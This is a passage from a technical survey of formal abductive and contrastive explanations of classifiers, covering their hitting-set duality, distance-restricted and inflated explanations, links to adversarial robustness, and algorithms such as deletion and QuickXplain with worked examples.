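| Instance | Left of $\{x_3 = 1\}$ | Left of $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$ | Abductive explanations |
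|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | {3} | {2} | {2,3} |
| (0,1,0) | {3} | {1} | {1,3} |
| (0,0,0) | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} and {2,3} |

The 2020 theorem holds for any set of permitted inputs, as long as both kinds of explanation use the same set. Unlike the 2019 theorem, it doesn't need every combination of feature values to count as an input, because the direct proof above never constructs a combination.

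### How many features an attack must change

Here, an attack is any change to the instance, of any size, that changes its predicted class. Changing the features that an attack alters is enough to change the class, so those features contain a contrastive explanation. By the duality, they also include at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

Conversely, every contrastive explanation has a witness, which differs from the instance in exactly the explanation's features. If it differed in fewer, the explanation wouldn't be minimal. The smallest number of features an attack must change is therefore the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. Under the $l_0$ measure, which counts changed features, the classifier is locally robust for a given $\epsilon$ exactly when every contrastive explanation has more than $\epsilon$ features. The other measures depend on how far each feature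 moves, which can't be determined from the explanations alone.

Finding the smallest contrastive explanation can take a lot of computation, but abductive explanations bound its size. The following two bounds come directly from the definitions.

If an instance has $k$ abductive explanations and no two of them share a feature, every attack changes at least $k$ features. An abductive explanation guarantees the prediction as long as all its features keep their values, so an attack must change at least one feature in each explanation. Since the explanations share no features, these are $k$ different features.

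If an instance with $m$ features has a non-empty abductive explanation of size $s$, then $m - s + 1$ is an upper bound on the number of features an attack needs to change. Removing any one feature from the explanation leaves $s - 1$ features that no longer guarantee the class, so some input agrees with the instance on all of them and gets another class. That input can differ from the instance only in the other $m - (s - 1)$ features.

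It is tempting to read the length of an explanation as a measure of robustness. A short explanation might suggest a secure decision, because so few features are needed to guarantee it. It might equally suggest a fragile one, because so much seems to depend on so little. Neither inference is valid. Take ten yes-or-no features, an input in which all ten are 1, and five different rules for predicting class 1:

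| Class 1 if | Length of each abductive explanation | Features an attack must change |
|---|---|---|
| feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at least one of the ten is 1 | 1 | 10 |
| features 1 to 5 are all 1 | 5 | 1 |
| at least five of the ten are 1 | 5 | 6 |
| all ten are 1 | 10 | 1 |

An explanation of length 1 is compatible with both the most fragile decision possible and the most robust. In general, if an explanation has length $s$, the minimum number of changes needed to alter the decision can be anywhere from 1 to $m - s + 1$. Only a very long explanation narrows this range much, and it does so by showing that the decision is fragile. The handwritten digits in the 2018 experiments had explanations of about 500 of the 784 pixels. From one such explanation, we can conclude only that some attack changes at most about 285 pixels.

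Several disjoint explanations give a higher lower bound than one, because an attack must change at least one feature in each. In the "at least one of the ten" case, each feature is an abductive explanation by itself, so the lower bound is 10, which is exact. In the "at least five of the ten" case, every set of five features is an abductive explanation. At most two such sets can be disjoint, so the lower bound is only 2, although an attack must change 6 features. Getting the exact number from abductive explanations requires finding the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every explanation, which in general requires the full list of explanations.

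### Listing both kinds together

According to Ignatiev and colleagues, no known algorithm lists abductive explanations directly. Contrastive explanations are easier to list, because a program can find one, exclude it and look for the next. One could therefore get the abductive explanations by listing all the contrastive ones and computing their minimal hitting sets. A better method builds both lists at once, much as the 2019 algorithm did for explanations and counterexamples. It adapts MARCO, an algorithm for listing the minimal contradictory subsets of a set of constraints, and alternates between two solvers. The first proposes a minimal set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain any abductive explanation already found. The second checks whether the set is sufficient. If it is, the program saves it as an abductive explanation. If it isn't, the second solver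 returns an exception, and the program takes the features in which the exception differs from the instance and reduces them to a contrastive explanation.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a small example that shows the alternation well. A decision list is a series of rules in which the first one that applies decides the class. This one has five features, each with value 0, 1 or 2:

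- If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, predict "no".
- Otherwise, if $x_3 \ne 1$, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, predict "no".

The instance has the value 1 for every feature and gets "no". A run might go as follows.

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | contrastive {2,3} |
| {2} | no | contrastive {1,3} |
| {3} | yes | abductive {3} |
| {1,2} | yes | abductive {1,2} |

Every set that hits both contrastive explanations now contains $\{3\}$ or $\{1,2\}$, so the run ends. The two abductive explanations are disjoint, so every attack must change at least two features, and changing the two features in either contrastive explanation is enough. Changing feature 3 alone wouldn't alter the prediction, because the first rule would still apply, though someone who saw only the explanation $\{3\}$ might expect it to.

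Each proposal yields one new explanation, either abductive or contrastive, so the number of proposals equals the total number of explanations. That total can be large. For example, the "at least five of the ten" rule has 252 abductive and 210 contrastive explanations for the input of all 1s.

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Each model had 50 trees of depth 3 per class. The program listed every explanation of both kinds for every input in six datasets about loans, credit, income, reoffending and spam.

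| Dataset | Abductive explanations per input | Contrastive explanations per input | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |

There were more contrastive explanations than abductive ones, but they were shorter. They averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the abductive ones. The spam figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the experimenters kept only ten words per email to make the computation manageable.

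The 2021 experiments covered 360 decision lists, some with more than 2,000 rules, trained on 72 datasets. The program listed all the explanations for every input within half an hour per model. Most inputs had a single abductive explanation and many more contrastive ones. The duality explains why there were more contrastive ones, since they are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations. If the only abductive explanation has $s$ features, each of those features is a contrastive explanation by itself. So for most inputs, some change to a single feature was enough to alter the prediction.

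A complete list of contrastive explanations also yields a shortest abductive explanation, which is a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing it this way is often faster than searching for it directly.

The shortest contrastive explanations are informative even when listing all of them is infeasible. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from fake ones made by an image generator, with 80% accuracy on test images. They then listed contrastive explanations, smallest first. For a real 6, many pixels near the edge of the image were contrastive explanations by themselves, so changing any one of them to a suitable shade made the model classify the image as fake. This happened because a flaw in the generator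 left a few grey pixels at the edges of its images, and the model had learned to use them to identify fakes.

Many of the same pixels ranked high in SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. For each of 100 random images, the researchers collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 per image, and compared them with an equal number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%, and it was 60% in a similar test with the digits 3 and 5. Random choice among all 784 pixels would give less than 10%, but that is a lenient baseline because neither method is likely to pick pixels that the model ignores.

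### From one changed input to a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one input with another class exists. At $(1,0,0)$, the explanation $\{2\}$ has the witness $(1,1,0)$, but the definition doesn't cover what happens if feature 3 also changes. Similarly, if a rejected applicant raises her income as advised but some other detail changes in the meantime, the bank may reject her again.

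Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, close this gap by explaining the witness. Let $Y$ be a contrastive explanation of $(v, c)$, and let its witness $y$ have class $q$. Choose an abductive explanation of $y$ that contains all of $Y$ and call it $X$. Then

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = y_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = q.$$

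The features in $Y$ take their new values from the witness. The rest of $X$, called the support, keeps its values from the original instance, because $y$ and $v$ differ only in $Y$. The features outside $X$ can take any values, and the new class still holds. Together, the changed features, witness and support form a conjunctive counterfactual explanation.

A suitable $X$ can always be found by starting with all the features of $y$, which are sufficient for $q$, and trying to drop only those outside $Y$. The resulting $X$ is minimal because no feature in $Y$ could be dropped either. If some feature $i$ in $Y$ could be, then changing $y$ by restoring feature $i$ to its value in $v$ would give an input that agrees with $y$ on the rest of $X$, so its class would still be $q$. But this input would differ from $v$ only in features of $Y$ other than $i$, so $Y$ would not have been minimal.

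The two cases at $(1,0,0)$ come out differently:

- **Changing feature 2.** The witness is $(1,1,0)$. Feature 1 has to stay, because $(0,1,0)$ is in class 0. Feature 3 can go, because $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ guarantees class 1. The support is $\{1\}$, and the guarantee is that setting $x_2$ to 1 while $x_1$ remains 1 gives class 1 whatever the value of $x_3$. It covers two inputs.
- **Changing feature 3.** The witness is $(1,0,1)$. Features 1 and 2 can both go, because $x_3 = 1$ guarantees class 1. The support is empty, and the guarantee covers all four inputs with $x_3 = 1$.

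The guaranteed values are $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$ and $\{x_3 = 1\}$, which are the two counterexamples from 2019. Deleting the values that the instance already has turns a counterexample into a contrastive explanation, and adding the support turns the explanation back into a counterexample.

The witness changes only the features in $Y$, but the free features may take any value, so most of the inputs in the region may not resemble the original instance at all. The region mainly shows an attacker which features they don't need to control, and it shows an applicant which circumstances can change without undoing the effect of the advice.

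An older approach in philosophy and logic evaluates claims like "if this were different, the outcome would be different" by checking the outcome in all the closest situations where the "if" part is true. A 2021 modal-logic framework applied this idea to classifiers and measured closeness by the number of changed features. At $(1,0,0)$ it gives the condition "$x_2$ or $x_3$", which combines both of the nearest inputs in class 1. Computing such a condition requires finding every nearest input in another class, and there may be exponentially many.

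### How large the regions are

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the 2026 method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. They trained boosted trees and small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, on each dataset. The method always finished within the five-minute limit, taking 2.1 seconds on average for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The search for all the nearest inputs, which they ran only on the trees, timed out in 428 cases. When it finished, it found up to 17,697 nearest inputs.

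| | Trees | Networks | Networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features, mean | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Changed features, median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support, mean | 8.2 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Region contains only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

Since the median is 1, at least half of the predictions in each group could be overturned by changing just one feature. That feature can take any value in its range, though, so the change may not be small.

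For the networks, more than a fifth of the regions contained only the witness. For these regions, the guarantee added nothing to an ordinary contrastive explanation. This was partly due to the choice of witness. The solver returns any input with another class, and 35.1% of the witnesses for the networks were barely across the boundary between classes. Almost every other feature then has to stay fixed to keep the witness in the new class. The improved witnesses change the same features but move them to the values that give the new class the largest lead. This step took about 4 milliseconds and cut the share of regions containing only the witness to 11.8%.

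The regions for the trees look more impressive than they are because the model never uses some of the free features. On a dataset of DNA sequences with 58 features, the trees used only one, so 98.3% of the features were free and the explanation was trivial. Counting only features that the model uses lowers the overall average share of free features from 58.3% to 48.9%.

The researchers also compared their method with three programs that each return a single changed input. Their explanations changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks. DiCE did best of the three programs on this measure, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to one of the others, which minimises the total amount of change rather than the number of features changed.

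One can also compute an abductive explanation for an input that DiCE returns. In 22.6% of cases for the trees, this explanation left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. The new class was then guaranteed without fixing that feature at its new value, so advising someone to change it makes little sense. The 2026 method avoids this problem because its abductive explanation always contains every changed feature.

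DiCE sometimes found the smaller change. On an animal classification dataset, it changed an average of 1.6 features to alter a network's prediction, while the contrastive explanations contained an average of 3.0. Both methods were correct, because a contrastive explanation need not be the smallest one. A program that stops at the first contrastive explanation it finds may overestimate the number of features an attack must change.

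## 2021 to 2023: explanations limited to nearby inputs

The explanations defined in 2020 let features change by any amount, while an adversarial example must lie within $\epsilon$ of the instance. The 2020 theorem therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is locally robust, unless distance is measured by the number of changed features. Using the 2019 construction to check local robustness requires a list of explanations for the whole feature space. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups of researchers addressed these limitations in nearly the same way, by restricting explanations to inputs near the instance.

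The problem is easy to see in the running example of Huang and Marques-Silva. The classifier has three real-valued features and predicts class 1 when

$$0 < x_1 < 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3,$$

and class 0 otherwise. The instance is $(1,1,1)$, which gets class 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the class, and so does raising either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 4. The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{1,2,3\}$, the entire input. It would be the same if the features had to move a million times further, so it is no help to someone who wants to know about changes of 0.1.

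### Adding a distance to the definitions

Huang and Marques-Silva add one condition to each of the earlier definitions. A set of features $X$ is sufficient within $\epsilon$ if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \ \wedge\ \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

A distance-restricted abductive explanation, or $\epsilon$-AXp, is such a set with no feature to spare. Similarly, a set $Y$ permits a change within $\epsilon$ if

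$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i \ \wedge\ \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \ne c,$$

and an $\epsilon$-CXp is a minimal set of this kind. The unrestricted explanations are a special case. With $m$ features, every input is within $l_0$ distance $m$ of the instance, so setting $\epsilon = m$ under $l_0$ removes the restriction.

Under the first definition, $X$ is sufficient within $\epsilon$ exactly when no adversarial example within $\epsilon$ has the same values as the instance on the features in $X$. Checking a candidate explanation is therefore a robustness query, so later methods compute explanations with tools built to find adversarial examples.

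### Two similar formulations

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) had already limited explanations to nearby inputs for neural networks that classify reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These networks represent each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. The paper allows each word's embedding to vary within a region, which can be a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the word or the smallest box that contains the $k$ words closest to it. An explanation is a set of words that, when held fixed, guarantees the class however the other words' embeddings vary within their regions.

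The regions were introduced because unrestricted explanations of text are often trivial, but restricting explanations to these regions may not help much. With balls of radius 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the whole review.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the idea mainly to images. It also covers models that output a number, such as one that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. For these models, the explanation must keep the output within a tolerance $\delta$ of its original value. For classifiers, $\delta$ is set to 0, which makes the definition the same as that of an $\epsilon$-AXp.

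| | Limit on the free features | Meaning of "minimal" | What the explanation guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | a separate region for each word | lowest total cost | the class |
| Wu and colleagues | one distance $\epsilon$ for the whole input | no feature can go | the class, or the output to within $\delta$ |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | one distance $\epsilon$ for the whole input | no feature can go | the class |

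Because of the difference in the first column, the same value of $\epsilon$ allows a larger change in the first formulation than in the other two when straight-line distance is used. If each of 25 words can move a distance of $\epsilon$, the text as a whole can move $5\epsilon$, because the squared distances add up to $25\epsilon^2$. Under $l_\infty$ this effect disappears, since the distance for the whole input is the largest change to any one number.

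Papers also define "optimal" differently. La Malfa and colleagues let the user assign a positive weight to each word and look for the explanation with the lowest total weight, which is the shortest one if all the weights are equal. Such an explanation never contains a removable word, since removing it would lower the total. Wu and colleagues call an explanation optimal if no feature can be removed from it, even if a shorter one exists.

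Neither paper defines contrastive explanations, but La Malfa and colleagues use the same idea to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can alter the class. This happens exactly when the remaining words are not sufficient to guarantee the class. For a review of the film *Frida*, their method found no explanation that left out all the proper names, so replacing the names with nearby points in the embedding space could change how the review was classified.

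### The duality within a distance

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the $\epsilon$-AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the $\epsilon$-CXps, and vice versa, when both use the same distance and the same $\epsilon$. The direct proof of the 2020 theorem also applies here because it works for any set of permitted inputs, in this case those within $\epsilon$ of the instance. Every witness or exception used in the proof is then also within $\epsilon$ of the instance. The same argument applies to the boxes around words.

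The 2019 theorem is harder to adapt, because the input its proof constructs may lie outside the permitted distance. For example, with two bits, the instance $(0,0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$ under $l_1$, the permitted inputs are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose $(1,0)$ gets class 0 and $(0,1)$ gets class 1. Among the permitted inputs, $\{x_1 = 1\}$ guarantees class 0 and $\{x_2 = 1\}$ rules it out. The two sets don't conflict, because $(1,1)$ matches both, but $(1,1)$ is at distance 2 and so isn't permitted.

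One of Huang and Marques-Silva's supporting propositions is too strong as printed, though the duality doesn't depend on it. According to the proposition, if an input $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v$ and the features in which they differ permit a change within $\epsilon$, then some adversarial example is at least as close to $v$ as $x$ is. In the three-feature classifier, $(0.9,1,1)$ differs from the instance only in feature 1, which permits a change within $\epsilon = 1$ under $l_1$. But $(0.9,1,1)$ is at distance 0.1, and no adversarial example is that close. The definition only ensures one within $\epsilon$. *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, a longer treatment published by Izza, Huang and colleagues in 2024, repeats the claim.

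### The empty explanation

If $X$ is the empty set, the definition of sufficiency within $\epsilon$ no longer fixes any feature. What remains is the condition that every input within $\epsilon$ gets class $c$, which is the definition of local robustness. So:

**The empty set is an $\epsilon$-AXp if and only if the classifier is locally robust at the instance for that $\epsilon$.**

When the empty set is sufficient, it is also the only $\epsilon$-AXp, because every other set contains it and therefore has features to spare.

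When an instance is locally robust, the list of $\epsilon$-CXps is empty. This is different from having an empty contrastive explanation, which would mean that the class could change without any change to the input. Izza and colleagues point out that the duality still holds. With no $\epsilon$-CXp to hit, the minimal hitting set is the empty set, which is therefore the only $\epsilon$-AXp. In the other direction, no set can share a feature with the empty set, so there is no $\epsilon$-CXp. Huang and Marques-Silva's procedure for finding one $\epsilon$-CXp starts with all the features, tries removing each in turn, and restores it if its removal leaves no adversarial example. On a locally robust instance, the procedure restores every feature and returns the whole input as a contrastive explanation. Izza and colleagues add a check at the start to prevent this.

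A non-empty $\epsilon$-AXp proves that the classifier is not robust within $\epsilon$ of the instance. Because the explanation is minimal, the empty set is not sufficient, so an adversarial example must exist within $\epsilon$. There is at least one for each feature in the explanation $X$. If feature $j$ is removed from $X$, some adversarial example within $\epsilon$ agrees with the instance on the rest of $X$. It must differ at feature $j$ because $X$ is sufficient. An explanation of 30 pixels therefore comes with at least 30 different adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues' method outputs one for each pixel as it builds the explanation.

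All of this requires the explanation to be minimal. The set of all features is sufficient for every instance and every $\epsilon$, so a sufficient set that might still have removable features does not show whether adversarial examples exist.

Wu and colleagues write that a robust input has "no valid explanation" and that a meaningful one requires a larger $\epsilon$. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants to know which pixels matter. For a safety check, however, an empty explanation is the best result because it means the input is robust, while a long list of important pixels is a bad sign.

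### One instance at every distance

Huang and Marques-Silva work out the case $\epsilon = 1$ for the instance $(1,1,1)$ of the three-feature classifier, with distance under $l_1$, the sum of all the changes. The only explanation of either kind in this case is $\{1\}$. The same rule gives the explanations for every other $\epsilon$.

At the instance, $4x_1$ exceeds $x_2 + x_3$ by 2. Lowering $x_1$ by $t$ reduces this margin by $4t$, while raising $x_2$ or $x_3$ by $t$ reduces it by only $t$. The smallest single-feature change that changes the class is therefore lowering $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5. Lowering it by exactly 0.5 makes $4x_1$ equal to $x_2 + x_3$, and the class is still 1. If $x_1$ is fixed, $x_2$ and $x_3$ must rise by more than 2 in total to change the class, and this increase can come from either feature alone.

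| $\epsilon$ under $l_1$ | $\epsilon$-CXps | $\epsilon$-AXp |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none | empty set |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2} and {3} | {1,2,3} |

The first row shows that the classifier is locally robust for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.5. In the second row, adversarial examples exist, but all of them change feature 1. Huang and Marques-Silva mention those with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 2$, at distance 1, though $x_1 = 0.49$ gives a closer one. The third row is the unrestricted explanation, which stays the same however large $\epsilon$ becomes.

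The guarantee in the second row covers only inputs in which $x_1$ is exactly 1 and the others move by at most 2 in total. It doesn't cover $(0.99, 1, 1)$, although that input also gets class 1.

### What grows with the distance

In this sweep, there is always exactly one explanation, and it only gets longer. Huang and Marques-Silva remark that the number of $\epsilon$-AXps never decreases as $\epsilon$ grows, but an example they give just afterwards contradicts this.

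Izza and colleagues' version of the example has two features, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The instance is $(1,1)$, which is in class 1, and only $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are in class 0. Distance is measured by $l_\infty$, the largest change to any one feature. Within distance $\epsilon = 0.5$ of the instance, the only adversarial example is $(0.5,0.5)$, which changes both features. Fixing either feature rules it out, so there are two abductive explanations, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$. At $\epsilon = 1$, changing either feature alone can also change the class, so both must be fixed and the only explanation is $\{1,2\}$.

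Huang and Marques-Silva used the example to show that a contrastive explanation, here $\{1,2\}$, can disappear as $\epsilon$ grows. They didn't draw the conclusion about abductive explanations. The 2024 paper revises the remark so that it concerns sets that need not be minimal. According to the new version, neither the number of sufficient sets nor the number of sets that permit a change decreases as $\epsilon$ grows.

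Only the part about sets that permit a change is right. An input within $\epsilon$ is also within any larger distance, so a set that permits a change continues to do so as $\epsilon$ grows. A sufficient set can stop being sufficient, because there are more inputs it has to cover, but an insufficient set can never become sufficient. Izza and colleagues prove both facts in the proposition that follows their remark. The two counts can't both be non-decreasing unless neither ever changes. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it don't permit a change, so with $m$ features the counts always add up to $2^m$. Here they add up to 4:

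| $\epsilon$ in the two-feature example | Abductive explanations | Sufficient sets | Sets that permit a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 (the empty set) | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more, but below 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The number of abductive explanations can also rise and fall repeatedly. The three-feature classifier shows this if we measure distance by $l_\infty$ instead of $l_1$. Each free feature can then move by the full $\epsilon$, so several small changes together may change the prediction when one of them alone would not. Lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ and $x_3$, all by $t$, reduces the margin by $6t$, so any $t$ over one third changes the prediction.

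| $\epsilon$ under $l_\infty$ | $\epsilon$-CXps | $\epsilon$-AXps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1,2} and {1,3} | {1} and {2,3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1} and {2,3} | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2} and {3} | {1,2,3} |

The number of abductive explanations goes from one to three, then to two, one, two and one.

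As $\epsilon$ grows, the shortest abductive explanation never gets shorter, because any set that is sufficient for a larger $\epsilon$ is also sufficient for a smaller one and so contains an explanation for it. But a program that returns one explanation per $\epsilon$ may not return the shortest. At 0.45 it might return $\{2,3\}$, while at 0.75 it would have to return $\{1\}$. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the decision depends on fewer features at the larger distance, or that features 2 and 3 have stopped mattering, even though $\{1\}$ was already an explanation at 0.45.

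Contrastive explanations also appear and disappear as $\epsilon$ grows, unless they are also contrastive explanations without a distance limit. A set that is one without a distance limit becomes an $\epsilon$-CXp when $\epsilon$ is large enough to include one of its witnesses. It remains one for every larger $\epsilon$, since none of its proper subsets permits a change of prediction at any distance. In the table, $\{1\}$ appears above 0.5, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ appear above 2, and all three stay. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* describes the case of $l_0$, where the required distance is the number of features in the set.

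Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of distance with an image of a handwritten 0. They start with the pixels that are irrelevant when each can take any shade, then colour in the pixels that also become irrelevant as they reduce $\epsilon$ to 10% and 5% of the brightness range. The shape of the 0 emerges from the pixels that remain. At 1%, every pixel is irrelevant, so the network is locally robust at that distance. Nested explanations like these always exist, because one can start with the explanation for the largest $\epsilon$ and keep removing features as $\epsilon$ falls.

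### Replacing fixed values with ranges

Limiting the distance restricts how much the free features can vary, but the features in the explanation must still keep their exact values. This is a severe condition for real-valued features, because an explanation that includes a patient's height of 1.825 metres doesn't cover a patient who is 1.826 metres tall.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, relax this condition. They start with an ordinary abductive explanation $X$, without a distance limit, and give each feature $j$ in it a set of values $E_j$ that includes $v_j$, such that

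$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in X} x_j \in E_j\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

The explanation is inflated if no $E_j$ can grow without breaking the guarantee. Their algorithm computes one by taking the features one at a time and adding values to each as long as a solver confirms that the class cannot change. They report that this takes not much more computation than finding the original explanation. They also define two kinds of inflated contrastive explanation and prove a hitting-set duality for each.

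One of their examples is a rule that treats a car as an accident risk if its driver isn't in the "adult" age group and the car is red, blue, green or black. For a young driver with a red car, the ordinary explanation is that the driver is young and the car is red. The inflated explanation is that the driver is young or senior and the car is one of those four colours. The paper's introduction to the example omits black from the inflated explanation, so the version given there is correct but not fully inflated.

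Their other example calculates a grade from four marks out of 10. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8. The quiz and project marks form one abductive explanation for the B. With a quiz mark of 5, even full marks for the exam and homework give an average of only 8.5, and the project mark keeps the score above 7. The inflated explanation allows quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8. The exact upper limits are just below 6.67 and 9, but the search stops short of them because it moves in small steps.

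Inflated explanations can also establish local robustness. If every range extends at least $\epsilon$ on both sides of the original value, the explanation covers every input within $\epsilon$ under $l_1$, $l_2$ or $l_\infty$, since no single feature can change by more than $\epsilon$ under any of these norms. With the exact limits, the student's grade is therefore locally robust for every $\epsilon$ below 1, but not for $\epsilon = 1$, because a project mark of 9 earns an A.

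The method doesn't always work so well, because the ranges depend on the order in which the algorithm inflates the features. For the three-feature classifier at $(1,1,1)$, starting with feature 1 gives $0.5 \le x_1 < 2$, which uses up the whole margin and limits $x_2$ and $x_3$ to values up to 1. Starting with feature 2 lets $x_2$ rise to 3, but then $x_3$ cannot rise and $x_1$ cannot fall. In both cases at least one feature cannot rise above 1, so neither result proves robustness for any $\epsilon$. Yet the ranges $2/3 \le x_1 < 2$, $x_2 \le 4/3$ and $x_3 \le 4/3$ also guarantee class 1, and they prove robustness under $l_\infty$ for every $\epsilon$ up to one third, which is the exact limit. An algorithm that extends each range as far as possible before moving to the next feature cannot find these ranges.

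## 2023 to 2026: computing explanations by searching for adversarial examples

One robustness query can check whether a set of features is sufficient within $\epsilon$, so any tool that answers such queries can also compute explanations. The solvers used for explanations could handle networks of only about 20 units. Much faster tools already existed for finding adversarial examples or proving that there are none, and Huang and Marques-Silva used them to compute explanations in 2023. Later systems differ mainly in how many queries they need and in what they do when a query goes unanswered.

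### Freeing one feature at a time

The simplest method is the deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues had already used in 2018 with a general solver. It starts with every feature fixed and frees each in turn, now testing each change with a robustness query. If the query finds an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ that agrees with the instance on all the features still fixed, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form an $\epsilon$-AXp. With $m$ features, this takes $m$ queries.

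The three-feature classifier from the previous section predicts class 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. For the instance $(1,1,1)$, with $\epsilon = 1$ under $l_1$, the run goes as follows.

| Feature freed | Still fixed | Adversarial example? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | yes, for example $(0.49, 1, 1)$ | fix it again |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | no: $4x_1 = 4$, and $x_2 + x_3$ is at most 3 | leave it free |
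| 3 | 1 | no, for the same reason | leave it free |

The result is $\{1\}$. It is sufficient because the algorithm leaves a feature free only after a proof that no adversarial example exists.

The final set is also minimal. When the algorithm tested a feature $i$ that stayed in the set, it found an adversarial example that agreed with the instance on every other feature fixed at the time. Later steps only free more features, so this example also agrees with the instance on the rest of the final set. If $i$ were removed, the set would no longer rule out this example.

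Huang and Marques-Silva list three requirements for the tool that answers the queries. It must be able to hold chosen features fixed, report only real adversarial examples (soundness), and find one whenever one exists (completeness). They assume nothing else about the classifier, so the method works for any classifier that has such a tool.

### The order of the features

At $\epsilon = 1$ under $l_1$, the only explanation is $\{1\}$, so the algorithm finds it regardless of the order in which it tries the features. Under $l_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 0.45$, the same instance has two explanations, $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and the order determines which one the algorithm finds. If it tries feature 1 first, it can free that feature, since $4x_1$ is at least 2.2 and $x_2 + x_3$ is still 2. It then has to keep features 2 and 3. If it tries feature 3 and then feature 2, it can free both and has to keep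 feature 1.

The algorithm is most likely to free the features it tries early, because almost all the others are still fixed. It can produce any explanation $X$ if it tries the features outside $X$ first. The fixed set then always contains $X$ and so stays sufficient, which lets the algorithm free all of those features. It must then keep every feature in $X$, because $X$ is minimal.

Some order therefore yields the shortest explanation, but finding that order is as hard as finding the explanation, so programs have to guess. VeriX, the image method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, ranks pixels by how sensitive the network's output is to each one and tries the least sensitive first. Izza and colleagues found that this ranking was faster to compute than one taken from LIME and often led to smaller explanations. In *FAME* (2026), Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues call the whole approach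 circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

### Fewer queries with QuickXplain

The deletion algorithm makes $m$ queries even if only one feature matters. Huang and Marques-Silva also adapted QuickXplain, Junker's 2004 algorithm for finding minimal conflicts among constraints. It can free many features with one query.

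QuickXplain first checks whether an adversarial example exists when no features are fixed. If none exists, the explanation is empty. Otherwise it splits the features into two halves and fixes the first half. If this rules out adversarial examples, it frees the whole second half in one step and continues the search in the first half. If not, it finds which features of the second half are also needed, fixes those, and then finds which features of the first half are needed in addition to them. It searches each half in the same way, splitting until single features remain.

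In the example at $\epsilon = 1$, the first query fixes no features and finds an adversarial example. The algorithm then splits the features into $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and its second query shows that fixing feature 1 is enough. It can therefore free features 2 and 3 together, but it must keep feature 1 fixed because the first query showed that at least one feature has to be. This takes two queries instead of three.

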